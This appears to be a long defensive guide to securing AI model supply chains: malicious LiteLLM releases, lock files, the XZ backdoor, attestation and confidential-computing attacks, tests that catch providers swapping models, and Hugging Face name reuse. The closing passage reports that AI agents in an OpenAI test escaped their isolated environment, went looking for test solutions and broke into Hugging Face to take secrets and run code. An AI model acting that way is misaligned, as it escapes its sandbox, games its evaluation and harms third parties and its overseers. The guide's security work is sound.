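Ollama version 0.17.1 fixes the flaw. Borecraft dates its release to 25 February 2026, but trackr.live's *Bleeding Llama* dates it to 1 May. February seems more likely, because Ollama had reached version 0.23.2 by about mid-May. Cyera, the security company that named the flaw, disclosed it on 5 May. Trackr.live says the release notes gave little sign of what version 0.17.1 fixed.

As with the Transformers flaws, a genuine copy of an older version is still vulnerable. Reports of flaws followed for LMCache in October 2026 and for llama.cpp in November. LMCache stores a model's intermediate results so that the model can answer faster. It often runs alongside vLLM, so an operator whose software inventory lists only vLLM could easily miss the LMCache warning.

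### Getting the intended version

Using the official release channel is still necessary because it avoids impostors like the fake Privacy Filter, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who has taken over that channel, as happened at LiteLLM.

Ollama's automatic updater for Windows called a function that was supposed to check each update's signature, but the function didn't check anything. Someone who read only the code that called it could have concluded that Ollama verified its updates. A simple way to test an updater is to change one byte of an update on a test machine and see whether the altered update still installs. On production machines, it is better to turn automatic updates off and install versions that somebody has approved.

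For Python packages, the main protection is a lock file. This is a list of every package an application needs, including the packages that those packages need, with an exact version and hash for each. An entry looks like this, with the hash shortened:

```
litellm==1.82.6 --hash=sha256:164a3ef3e19f309e…
```

With this entry, a build on 24 March would have installed the clean version 1.82.6 while PyPI was offering 1.82.8 as the latest. PyPI recommends making lock files with tools such as `uv lock` and `pip-compile --generate-hashes`. It warns that the popular command `pip freeze` doesn't make a real lock file because it records versions without hashes.

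A developer who updated the lock file during the attack would have locked in the malicious version, and its hash would have been correct. A lock file also protects only the organisation's own builds. FutureSearch notes that if an organisation publishes a library that accepts any recent version of LiteLLM, everyone who installs the library gets the newest one, regardless of the organisation's lock file.

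The tools that build and scan the software also need to be pinned, since the March attack came in through a scanner. Anything from GitHub should be pinned to a commit, because the attackers moved Trivy's tags. Container images should be pinned to a hash, because the `latest` tag led to malware in October.

### Using publishing records

PyPI lets a project's build service log in with a short-lived token instead of a permanent key. Releases made this way can carry a signed record of where they came from, similar to those SLSA describes. A user can then notice when a release didn't come through the project's usual workflow.

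Such a check would probably have caught the March attack if LiteLLM had been publishing these records. Even without them, users could have noticed that LiteLLM's GitHub page had no release matching version 1.82.8. Someone who compared the package with the source code would have found an extra file.

The October attack was harder to spot because the image's signature was genuine. However, the image's build record listed `Berri-AI/litellm` as the source. A program that required the exact name `BerriAI/litellm` should have rejected the image, while a person could easily have missed the hyphen. Software is better than people at this comparison, provided that someone has specified which repository to expect.

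LiteLLM has since replaced its stored signing key with short-lived keys like those Sigstore uses. This alone wouldn't have prevented the October attack, because the attackers controlled the pipeline that did the signing.

### Finding affected machines and limiting the damage

When an attack or flaw is reported, the operator needs to know which machines have the affected version. Asking whether the organisation uses LiteLLM isn't enough, because the engineer at FutureSearch had never chosen to install it on that machine. A bill of materials generated automatically for each build works better because it also lists indirect dependencies.

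It helps to have this list before an attack. The October malware ran whenever Python started, so even the usual command for checking an installed package would have set it off, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*. An operator with a stored list could search that list without touching the infected machine.

Restricting what the software can access helps against both malware and honest mistakes. A gateway that connects to two model providers needs a key for each, but not an administrator's cloud password. Limiting access in this way would have left much less for the LiteLLM malware to steal. The same applies to build systems. After the March attack, LiteLLM moved to a release system with isolated environments, which should keep a malicious scanner away from the publishing credentials.

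Network restrictions would have blocked the theft in several of these cases. The malware sent its data to `models.litellm.cloud` in March and to `litellm.dev` in October. Both names look plausible in a log, but a firewall that allowed only the addresses of the organisation's model providers would have blocked them. In the Ollama case, the attacker had to reach the server from outside and then make it upload a model. Putting Ollama behind a login and blocking its outgoing connections would have stopped both steps, even on servers that hadn't been updated. A staff member with a valid login could still have tried the first step, so the update was also necessary.

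### When to install an update

The simplest protection against a malicious release is to wait. PyPI gives three days as an example, which in the package installer uv takes two lines of configuration:

```toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

The installer then ignores any package less than three days old. PyPI withdrew the malicious LiteLLM versions after about two and a half hours in March and under two hours in October, so even a one-day wait would have avoided both.

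The risk of infection depends on how often a machine installs the latest version. A server that did so once a day, at a random time, had about an 11% chance of getting the malware in March and a 7% chance in October, or 17% for at least one of the two. A build system that did so every hour would have installed the malware both times.

Waiting before installing a new release gives security firms time to find malware in it, because they check new packages whether or not their customers install them. In October, several firms identified the malware within six minutes of publication, according to TecnoAndroid. PyPI took more than an hour and a half after that to withdraw the release, which suggests that a wait of a few hours would leave little margin. One objection is that if everyone waited three days, malware might go unnoticed for three days. The March attack gives this objection some weight,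 since a victim's crashed machine exposed it. Malware that stayed harmless for a week could also outlast a three-day wait, although researchers would have that week to find it.

But the wait also delays fixes. The table applies different waiting periods to the Ollama flaw, using both dates given for version 0.17.1.

| Wait after each release | Malicious LiteLLM versions | Ollama fix, if released on 25 February | Ollama fix, if released on 1 May |
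|---|---|---|---|
| None | Installed if an update fell in the window | 69 days before disclosure | 4 days before disclosure |
| 3 days | Avoided | 66 days before | 1 day before |
| 14 days | Avoided | 55 days before | 10 days after |
| 30 days | Avoided | 39 days before | 26 days after |

The three-day wait works well with either date. The longer waits add no protection against the LiteLLM attacks over the three-day wait, and they could have left an Ollama server exposed for weeks after the flaw was disclosed. There was also some risk before disclosure, because Ollama is open source and an attacker could have worked out the flaw by studying the fix.

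The table assumes that the organisation installs each update as soon as the waiting period ends, but many organisations update only when they hear about a security problem. If 0.17.1 did come out in February, they would have had no reason to install it for more than two months, because its release notes were vague. A waiting period therefore needs an installation deadline as well. For most inference software, an organisation could wait three days and then install the update within two weeks, after the usual tests.

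Fixes for known security flaws need a separate rule. Dependabot and another update tool, Renovate, already skip the waiting period for security fixes by default. This is sensible, but attackers can exploit it by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix. The maker's announcement isn't enough evidence, because an attacker may control the maker's accounts. During the March attack, someone used the LiteLLM owner's account to close the public report of the malware as "not planned", and FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers had taken over the account. The exception should require an entry in a public vulnerability database or a report from a security company that names the flaw and the fixed version.

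Once such a report appears, the operator should first find out whether the flaw affects the organisation's servers and, if it does, cut off access to the vulnerable function the same day. For Ollama, this meant closing the server to outside connections, which takes minutes and requires no installation. That leaves time to check the new version's hash, source and publishing record before installing it, ideally within a day or two.

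The operator should also choose the oldest supported version that contains the fix, unless a newer one fixes something else that matters. On 5 May, Ollama 0.17.1 was at least four days old by either account, so an organisation with a three-day wait could have installed it without an exception. The two rules conflict only when the fix is still within the waiting period. In that case, a server that strangers can reach and that holds valuable keys should get the new version as soon as someone has checked it. A server that the operator has already isolated can usually wait the three days.

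After a malicious release, the operator should disconnect the affected machines, replace every credential they held and rebuild them from a lock file made before the attack. Updating alone isn't enough, because a newer version may not be safe and the attackers would still have the stolen credentials. After the October attack, LiteLLM recommended rebuilding with 1.106.2, the last version before the malicious one.

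## Sourcing the operating system and proving what is running

A lock file fixes the versions of an inference engine and its packages, but not the operating system underneath them. Someone who controls that system can read the weights and every prompt, and can make a hash check report success on a file that has changed. The operating system must therefore come from a trustworthy source. If someone else owns the machine, the operator also needs evidence of what is running, in a form the owner can't easily fake.

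### Choosing a base image

A server that runs containers usually has two sets of operating-system files. The host has the GPU driver and the kernel, which controls memory and devices. Each container image adds its own libraries and tools, normally on top of a base image from a Linux distribution.

A good base image has a maintainer who will still be fixing it in a few years. Debian releases get security fixes for about five years, long-term Ubuntu releases for at least five, and Red Hat Enterprise Linux for ten. An image from an unknown account on a public registry may get no fixes, even if it began as a copy of Debian.

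A reviewer can judge how fast a distribution fixes flaws by taking ten recent serious flaws in packages the organisation uses and comparing the date each became public with the date of its fix. Version numbers don't always show whether a flaw has been fixed, because Debian and Red Hat often add a fix to the old version instead of moving to a new one. A scanner that compares only version numbers may therefore report flaws they have already fixed.

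An image should also contain as little as possible. Many inference engines build on NVIDIA's CUDA images, which come in three sizes. The largest includes compilers that a production server doesn't need, so a team can compile its software in that image and copy the result into a smaller one. Some base images leave out the command shell. That gives an intruder fewer tools and the operator fewer packages to patch, but it makes faults harder to investigate.

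Another point in Debian's favour is that outsiders can reproduce most of its packages. They can't do this for NVIDIA's closed-source libraries.

After choosing an image, the operator should pin it by its hash in the build file:

```
FROM debian:13-slim@sha256:<64 characters>
```

If the build then installs packages with `apt-get`, it gets whatever versions the distribution offers that day. To avoid this, the team can install from a dated snapshot of the package archive, or build the image once and deploy the finished image by its own hash. A pinned image also never receives security fixes, so a person or an automatic tool has to propose a new hash regularly.

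### How a trusted project shipped a backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that nearly every Linux distribution includes. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely alone. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. Other accounts, probably controlled by the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer with the right to publish releases.

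On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 of XZ, which contained a backdoor. Most of it was in compressed files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public source repository, so someone who reviewed only the repository would have missed it. On some distributions, the SSH server, which handles remote logins, loads the XZ library indirectly. On those systems, the backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands without logging in.

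Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached test and fast-moving versions of Debian, Fedora and openSUSE, but not Debian's stable release or Red Hat's enterprise Linux. No attack using it is publicly known.

The release would have passed many of the checks described so far. It came from the real project, a legitimate maintainer had signed it, and its hash was correct. Rebuilding a distribution's package from the same archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but few people made that comparison. The three-day wait suggested for inference software wouldn't have helped, because the backdoor went unnoticed for 34 days.

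Slow-moving distributions avoided the backdoor because they rarely adopt new software versions. That is a good reason to use a stable release for the host, although an attacker who stayed hidden for two years would have reached stable releases too. A container image without an SSH server would have contained the malicious library but not the program that the backdoor attacked.

A pin can preserve such a mistake. In August 2025, the security company Binarly reported that more than 30 images on Docker Hub still contained the backdoor, including old Debian images. Anyone who had pinned one of them would have kept getting the backdoored version.

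### Drivers, firmware and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

The GPU driver runs partly inside the host's kernel, so a flaw in it can give a program control of the whole machine. Operators should get the driver from NVIDIA's or the distribution's signed package repository and follow NVIDIA's security bulletins, since updating the containers doesn't update the driver.

Firmware needs the same attention as the operating system but is easier to forget. Most servers have a management controller, a small separate computer that can reinstall the operating system even when the server is switched off. In 2025 the US cyber-security agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC controller firmware that let them bypass the login. Management controllers should be on a network that can't be reached from the internet or from the containers.

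The NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets a container use a GPU. A container ordinarily can't access the host's devices or files, so before it starts, the toolkit runs helper programs on the host with administrator rights to place the GPU's device files and driver libraries inside it. These helpers have to process files and settings from the container image, which may come from an unknown source. If an image can exploit a helper, it can use the helper's administrator rights to act on the host before the container's restrictions take effect.

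| Flaw | Made public | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | An image could change a file path after the toolkit had checked it and before it used it | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | The first fix was incomplete, so a similar trick still worked | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | A helper with administrator rights accepted a setting from the image that made it load the attacker's code | 1.17.8 |

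All three could give an attacker access to the host. The security company Wiz demonstrated the last one with an image defined in only three lines. An operator who installed the 2024 fix on the day it came out was still vulnerable to both later flaws.

The attacker has to get someone to run a malicious image. A company that runs only its own pinned images is fairly safe, while a cloud service that runs customers' images side by side on one host could expose every customer's data. Such a service shouldn't rely on containers alone to separate its customers. Giving each customer a virtual machine with its own kernel and GPU confines an attack through a toolkit flaw to that customer's machine.

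### From power-on to the loaded model

Even well-chosen software can change after installation. An intruder with administrator rights can replace the kernel with one that hides the change from every program on the machine. Evidence about the kernel therefore has to begin with something that starts before it and that it can't alter.

With secure boot, the server's firmware starts a boot loader only if its signature matches a key on the firmware's list of accepted keys, and the boot loader then checks the kernel. This blocks unsigned software, but not an old signed boot loader with a known flaw unless someone has added it to the list of revoked versions. Secure boot also leaves no evidence that a remote customer could check.

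Measured boot creates that evidence. Before each stage starts the next one, it computes the next stage's hash and sends it to a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip combines the hash with the value it already holds:

new value = SHA-256(old value followed by the new hash)

Software can add to this value but can't set it, so it reaches the expected final value only if the expected components start in the expected order. If malware starts third and then reports a clean fourth component, the final value is still wrong.

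The rest of the chain turns this value into a decision about the model:

1. A verifier on another machine sends the server a random number. The chip signs the number together with its current values. The random number prevents someone from replaying an old report.
2. The verifier checks the signature and compares the values with those of approved software. Each kernel or firmware update changes them, so the operator has to work out the new values before rolling out the update.
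3. The GPU provides its own report. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that on Nvidia's Hopper chips a security processor checks the signatures on the GPU's firmware before starting it. The GPU signs its report with a key that derives from identities built into the silicon.
4. A program on the server hashes the model's files and compares them with the approved manifest.
5. Only then does the verifier release what the server needs to do useful work, such as database credentials or the key that decrypts the weights.

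The fourth step is the easiest to get wrong. The chip's values normally cover the software that started the machine, not the 140 GB of weights loaded later, so a report can look correct even when the server loads the wrong model. To prevent this, the operator can build the approved manifest's hash into the loading program and make the program refuse to load anything that doesn't match. If the report then shows that exact program, it is also evidence of which model the server can load.

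KServe has adopted a related method. According to Kliukovkin, the helper program that downloads a model can now also decrypt it inside protected memory. This limits who can read the weights but doesn't check that they are the approved ones.

The processor hashes the files before copying them to the GPU, which still leaves a gap between checking and use. Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing the weights on the GPU, with a protected connection between the GPU and the virtual machine. They list hardware evidence for this step as a future capability that depends on TDX Connect, a new Intel feature.

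### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing is meant to stop the owner of a rented server from reading its memory, which a TPM report doesn't do. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host never gets. It also signs a report of the software the virtual machine started with, so it takes over much of the TPM's role.

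*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how Nvidia extends confidential computing to the GPU. The processor and GPU encrypt the data they exchange, and on Blackwell servers the GPUs also encrypt the traffic among themselves. The host can run the model without seeing the prompts, answers or weights. It can still switch the machine off, and it can see when requests arrive and roughly how long the answers are.

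The customer has to trust the companies that designed the processor and the GPU, everyone who wrote the software inside the virtual machine, and anyone with physical access to the server. A malicious package like LiteLLM 1.82.8 would have stolen credentials from a confidential machine just as easily, because it would have run inside the protected area.

### Attacks on the guarantee

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed how much depends on physical access. They built a device that sits between a server's processor and memory and records the encrypted data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts.

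The attack works because the encryption is deterministic, meaning the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same result. An observer can't read the data but can recognise when it repeats. Chuang and colleagues triggered a calculation that used an Intel signing key, matched the repeating patterns against a table, and worked out the key. The machine had all current updates and a fully trusted status.

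With this key, the researchers could sign reports for machines that had no protection. They also presented a report from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own, and ran an unprotected language-model service that passed both checks. Intel told them that a software update can't change the memory encryption on current processors. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, because SEV-SNP's guarantees don't cover physical attacks.

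An attacker needs access to the server room and control of the host's operating system. The server's owner has both, so a report from an unknown operator's machine is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence when the machine is in a large cloud company's data centre and the customer mainly worries about outside intruders or other tenants. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that the hardware is in a secure location, or accepting only specific processors known to be in one.

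Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that runs unauthorised code on the chip's small security processor, then extracts the secret used to derive the key that signs reports. A cautious verifier would reject reports from Milan processors whenever the host isn't trustworthy. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, also cites WeSee, which uses malicious interrupts, and two attacks that make different memory addresses refer to the same location.

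Confidential computing makes spying on a customer much harder for an employee or intruder with only remote access to the host. But it shouldn't be the only protection for data that the server's owner would spend $1,000 to steal.

### What the protection costs

Several teams have measured how much confidential mode slows models down, with results ranging from almost nothing to more than a third. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested a small Llama model on one H100 GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used a confidential machine that anyone can rent from Google Cloud.

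| Study | Set-up | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | H100, 8-billion-weight model | 15.4% of throughput with one request at a time, 2.9% with 64 |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, models with 7 and 30 billion weights | 15.0% and 17.5% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, well-configured software | About 1–3% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, unsuitable configurations | About 30–40% of throughput |
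| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the difference by the slower speed. The table divides it by the normal speed, the usual way to express a loss. Wang and colleagues also found that users waited 21–28% longer on average, and recommend reserving 15–25% extra capacity.

Asad and Grunseid explain why the results vary so much. Encryption doesn't slow the GPU's calculations, but it adds about 12 microseconds to each command the processor sends to the GPU. A simulated model needed about 181 commands for each step of its answer, and confidential mode made the step take 2.4 times as long. When the software combined the commands into one package, the slowdown was 4%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which develops software for checking such reports, so they have an interest in showing a small slowdown.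 However, they compared both modes on the same machine and published the unfavourable results too.

*EnclaveX* (2026) found that the penalty also shrank on Nvidia's H200 as requests grew longer and the GPU processed more of them together. Its additional software for checking reports didn't slow the answers.

None of these figures shows that a deployment is secure. Asad and Grunseid assume the protection works and don't measure how long the checks take at start-up. Wang and colleagues tested with secure boot switched off, and rightly don't claim that their configuration was fully secure.

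### What an outside provider can prove

A company that sends its prompts to a provider never receives the weights, so it can't check them against a known hash. The provider can save money by advertising a large open-weight model and serving a smaller or heavily quantised one, and the customer may not notice. A contract can forbid this substitution, but someone still has to detect it.

A provider can run the model on a confidential machine and give customers the machine's signed report. Cai and colleagues consider this the most robust solution, though it requires the provider to cooperate and to use open-source serving software, so that customers can work out the expected measurements. The customer's program must also check that its encrypted connection ends inside the machine the report describes. Otherwise the provider could show a report from one server and answer from another.

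Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is a well-known service of this kind. An iPhone sends a request only to servers whose reported software appears in a public log, and outside researchers can inspect that software.

A customer using an open-weight model can compare the reported hash with that of the lab's release. If the model is closed, the customer can only compare the hash with earlier ones to check whether the provider has changed the files, which is still useful if they tested an earlier version.

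In theory, cryptography could prove each answer correct without special hardware. But *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition network. Most customers can therefore only study the answers they receive.

### Testing whether a hosted model is the right one

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it. Cai and colleagues found that models' answers often named the right family, but gave the correct size or level of quantisation less than 5% of the time. A provider can also add a hidden instruction that makes the model give another name. Benchmarks don't help much in detecting quantisation. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and a version with 8-bit weights scored 77.8%.

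Checking that a provider's answers are identical to those from the same model run locally is also unreliable. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several providers with randomness switched off, and the outputs never exactly matched those from their own local run. Small rounding differences between machines can change one word, which then changes everything after it.

#### Comparing two sets of answers

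Gao and colleagues compare the overall pattern of many answers instead. Their test sends the same 25 prompts, about ten times each, to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model. It measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same token, a word or part of a word. It then calculates:

similarity within the trusted answers + similarity within the provider's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

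Suppose answers within each group match at 12 of 50 positions on average, but answers from different groups match at only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both groups came from the same model, the result would be close to 0. The test compares the result with what chance alone would produce, using a threshold at which an honest provider fails 5% of the time.

At that setting, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against quantisation and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. It was much less likely to detect 16-bit weights in place of 32-bit ones, but few customers would object to that change. It almost always detected a completely different model, and it detected swaps between some closely related Llama models about 75% of the time.

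In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, and 11 failed. The test had a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, so fewer than one failure would be expected by chance. Each audit cost under a dollar. A provider could have failed because of a mistake in its settings rather than dishonesty, but only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the answers. The paper discloses that one of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The code is public. The results are too old to be strong evidence about these companies today.

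Cai and colleagues then looked for ways to defeat the test. When a provider used the 8-bit version for only 20% of requests, the test did no better than chance. They also found that on smaller models the test's power was less than 20%, even when every answer came from the quantised version. This is hard to reconcile with the 77.4% median. Cai and colleagues' method of setting the test's threshold can reduce its power somewhat, but that may not explain the whole difference.

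They had more success with the probabilities that some services return for each token, which change with even small changes in the weights. But a provider can stop returning them. It can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so an auditor should use prompts that resemble the organisation's normal requests.

#### Looking for a few wrong answers

A provider that substitutes a different model for one request in ten is hard to catch because honest providers also run the same model in different ways. They choose different randomness settings, discourage repetition or add standard instructions, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that tolerates these differences. The test needs only one answer per prompt, but the auditor must have the claimed model's weights.

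The auditor runs each answer through the local copy and measures how surprising its words are under that model. If the expected total surprise for an answer is 40, with a standard deviation of 5, an answer that scores 58 is 3.6 standard deviations too surprising. Before counting the answers that are too surprising, the test adjusts one randomness setting so that the whole batch is about as surprising as expected. This removes most of the effect of a provider's settings, which shift all the answers together, while answers from another model tend to stand out individually. The provider fails if too many answers are still more than 3 standard deviations too surprising. For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200.

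The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 services that Mei and colleagues classed as honest based on the services' documentation and a short test. The next table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect a provider that took 10% of its answers from a substitute model. Mei and colleagues simulated these providers by mixing real answers from the substitute with answers from the claimed model.

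| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

The test works well unless the substitute is the previous version of the same model. Even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted, it caught the developer's own Qwen3.6-27B service only 7% of the time on long answers. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test caught none of the substitutions in the short-answer comparison, partly because Mei and colleagues set its threshold very loosely so that it would accept every honest configuration they could think of.

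This test is a poor choice for detecting heavier quantisation. Mei and colleagues count 8-bit and 4-bit weights as legitimate configurations, and services that used a 4-bit format nearly always passed the test on short answers. A customer who pays for full precision should use Gao and colleagues' method, with a reference copy run at exactly that precision and with the same settings.

The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of cases in which the model was different and only 8% of those with a small change in randomness. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model used a different amount of reasoning, so an auditor has to know the reasoning setting. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers relays, which pass requests on to other companies' models, and also tries to estimate what share of answers comes from a substituted model.

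For closed models, an auditor can use the developer's official service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested unofficial resellers this way. On mathematics and science questions, the models one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave measurably different answers from OpenAI's own. According to the study, passing such a test doesn't certify that a service is faithful.

#### Using the tests in practice

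An audit with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated monthly, has a 46% chance of flagging an honest provider at least once a year. A customer should therefore repeat a failed test with new prompts before complaining. If the results are independent, an honest provider has only a 1 in 400 chance of failing both tests. But an unusual setting could make an honest provider fail every time. In Mei and colleagues' study, one service that adds its own standard instructions failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

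After a second failure, the customer can ask the provider which version, precision and standard instructions it uses, reproduce that setup locally and test again. If the difference remains and the provider can't explain it, the customer can switch providers or self-host the model.

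## Running an internal registry, from download to withdrawal

An organisation that hosts its own models can keep the approved versions in an internal registry, from which its production servers download them. The servers then don't depend on whatever a public hub offers under a given name that day. The registry's records also list which versions the organisation approved and where it used them, which helps when a model has to be withdrawn.

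### Why a model's name isn't a stable reference

The files under a model's name can change while the account that publishes them stays the same, as with the Mir2k templates. The account can also get a new owner.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes what can happen after someone deletes a Hugging Face account. Anyone can register the account's name again and upload a model under the old model's name. Programs that download the model by name then get the new owner's files.

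If the old owner deleted the account without transferring its models, requests fail with the code 404 ("not found") until someone takes the name, so users have a chance to notice. A transfer is harder to spot because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names (code 307), so they keep working. In Saraf and Balassiano's fictional example, Dentalligence buys another company, DentalAI, moves DentalAI's models to its own account and deletes the old account. Once an attacker registers the name DentalAI and uploads a model under one of the old model names, the redirect stops and users get the attacker's model without any interruption.

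The researchers tried this on two cloud platforms whose catalogues include models from Hugging Face. On Google's Vertex AI, they found models that Google had verified for deployment even though the model authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of these account names and uploaded a model that connected back to their server. Deploying it gave them a command line inside the container that ran the model, though Google had limited what that container could reach. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them initial access to the customer's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code afterwards.

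Google has fixed at least part of the problem. Saraf and Balassiano reported it in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. The scan might miss an author name that someone re-registers within hours, since the author would exist again by the next scan. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but in their September 2025 report they describe no fix by either company and conclude that the risk remains. Either company may have changed something since.

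They also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects and in the catalogue of Kaggle, Google's data-science site. A company that accepts one of these catalogues as a source may therefore be relying on Hugging Face account names without knowing it.

Pinning a commit prevents the substitution, because a commit's identifier depends on the folder's contents and history. If an attacker takes over the account, a request for the old commit returns the original files if the attacker copied the old history, and fails otherwise. A failed request can still cause an outage, so Saraf and Balassiano recommend keeping a copy in trusted storage for production. They also recommend searching source code for reusable model names, including in default settings and comments. This search has to be regular, because the 404 and 307 codes stop being a warning once somebody has registered the name.

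### From request to deployment

For example, the support team's request for OpenAI's Privacy Filter gives the exact account name, the purpose and the risk level, which in this case is critical.

A download program fetches the model, so nobody on the team has to. It looks up the current commit once, and every later step uses that commit:

```
hf download openai/privacy-filter \
  --revision <40-character commit> \
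  --local-dir /quarantine/request-112
```

The program runs on a machine that can reach the hub but has no production credentials, and production servers can't read the quarantine folder. When the download finishes, the program hashes every file and writes a manifest. It sends the manifest to a separate store where it can add records but not change them, so someone who later alters the files can't also alter the manifest.

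The reviewer checks the quarantined copy for hostile code, compares the template and tokenizer with the developer's, verifies any signature and runs the organisation's own tests. The record should include the version of each tool. If staff later learn that a scanner missed a certain attack before version 2.4, they can then list the models that only older versions examined.

The approvers' decision applies to the manifest's hash. Another program then hashes the quarantined files again, compares them with the approved manifest and copies them into the registry. Without this second hashing, someone could change a file between the review and the copy. The finished entry might look like this:

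```yaml
source: openai/privacy-filter
commit: <40 characters>
manifest_sha256: <64 characters>
made_from: none
use: critical
approved_by: [security reviewer, customer data owner]
expires: 2027-06-01
status: approved
```

If the team later quantises the model, the new version gets its own entry, with the original's manifest hash in the `made_from` field.

Production servers request the model by its manifest hash, and the loading program stops if any file differs. Kliukovkin adds that a server should store the result of a check under the files' hash and never under their address. Otherwise it could accept new files because older ones at the same address had passed. A firewall should also block production servers from reaching public hubs. The setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` stops Hugging Face's library from contacting the hub, but a developer can remove the setting, so the firewall is still needed.

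| Step | What staff or programs record | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Requester, purpose, risk level, account name and how the requester found it | Nobody |
| Download | Commit, time, and each file's path, size and hash | Nobody; a different file needs a new download |
| Checks | Tools, versions, results and errors | The head of security, with a written reason and an end date |
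| Decision | Approvers, permitted use, expiry date and exceptions | The head of security, joined by an executive for critical use |
| Copy into the registry | Manifest hash, time, and the model it was made from | Nobody |
| Deployment | Server, application, time and the hash it loaded | Two on-call engineers together, for up to 24 hours |

The last override is for emergencies, such as when an approved model fails at night and the only replacement is still under review. It should alert the security team immediately and expire automatically. Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, which would make some of these overrides unnecessary.

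Registry administrators control the software, so in practice they can override all of this. Keeping the manifests and decisions in a store that someone else administers at least makes the registry administrators' changes visible.

### How teams bypass the registry

Many bypasses of the registry are accidental. A developer installs a tool that downloads its default model the first time it starts. Others are deliberate, usually because a review is taking too long. An engineer might copy a model from a laptop to a shared folder, build it into a container image, or deploy it from a cloud catalogue.

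The first kind is easiest to find in network logs. Encryption usually hides which model a machine requested, but the logs still record the destination and the amount of data. If a production server receives 40 kilobytes from Hugging Face, a library probably just checked for a newer version. That is still worth correcting because it means the server's configuration contains a hub name. If the server receives 16 gigabytes, someone has probably downloaded a model, since 8 billion 16-bit weights take up that much space.

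A useful weekly report would list every production machine that received more than 100 megabytes from a known hub and compare the list with the approved downloads. It should include traffic from the separate addresses that hubs use to serve large files, and from other sources such as Ollama's library.

Some copies never appear in these logs. An engineer can bring a model in on a disk or download it at home. When a cloud catalogue fetches a model from Hugging Face, the traffic may stay within the cloud company's network, so the organisation has to check its cloud account's deployment records. For models that arrive in other ways, it has to hash the files on its servers and look for hashes that aren't in the registry.

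When a team bypasses the registry, the first step should be to ask why. If five teams did so in a month because reviews take three weeks, they will mostly respond to a stricter firewall by finding another way around the registry.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. OpenAI explains in its technical report that agents running on these models escaped the isolated test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might have solutions to the test, and went looking for them.

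The agents got into Hugging Face through the system that processes uploaded datasets. Hugging Face's summary, reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), describes two methods. One made the servers return their own files, including secrets and tokens, and the other let the agents run code.

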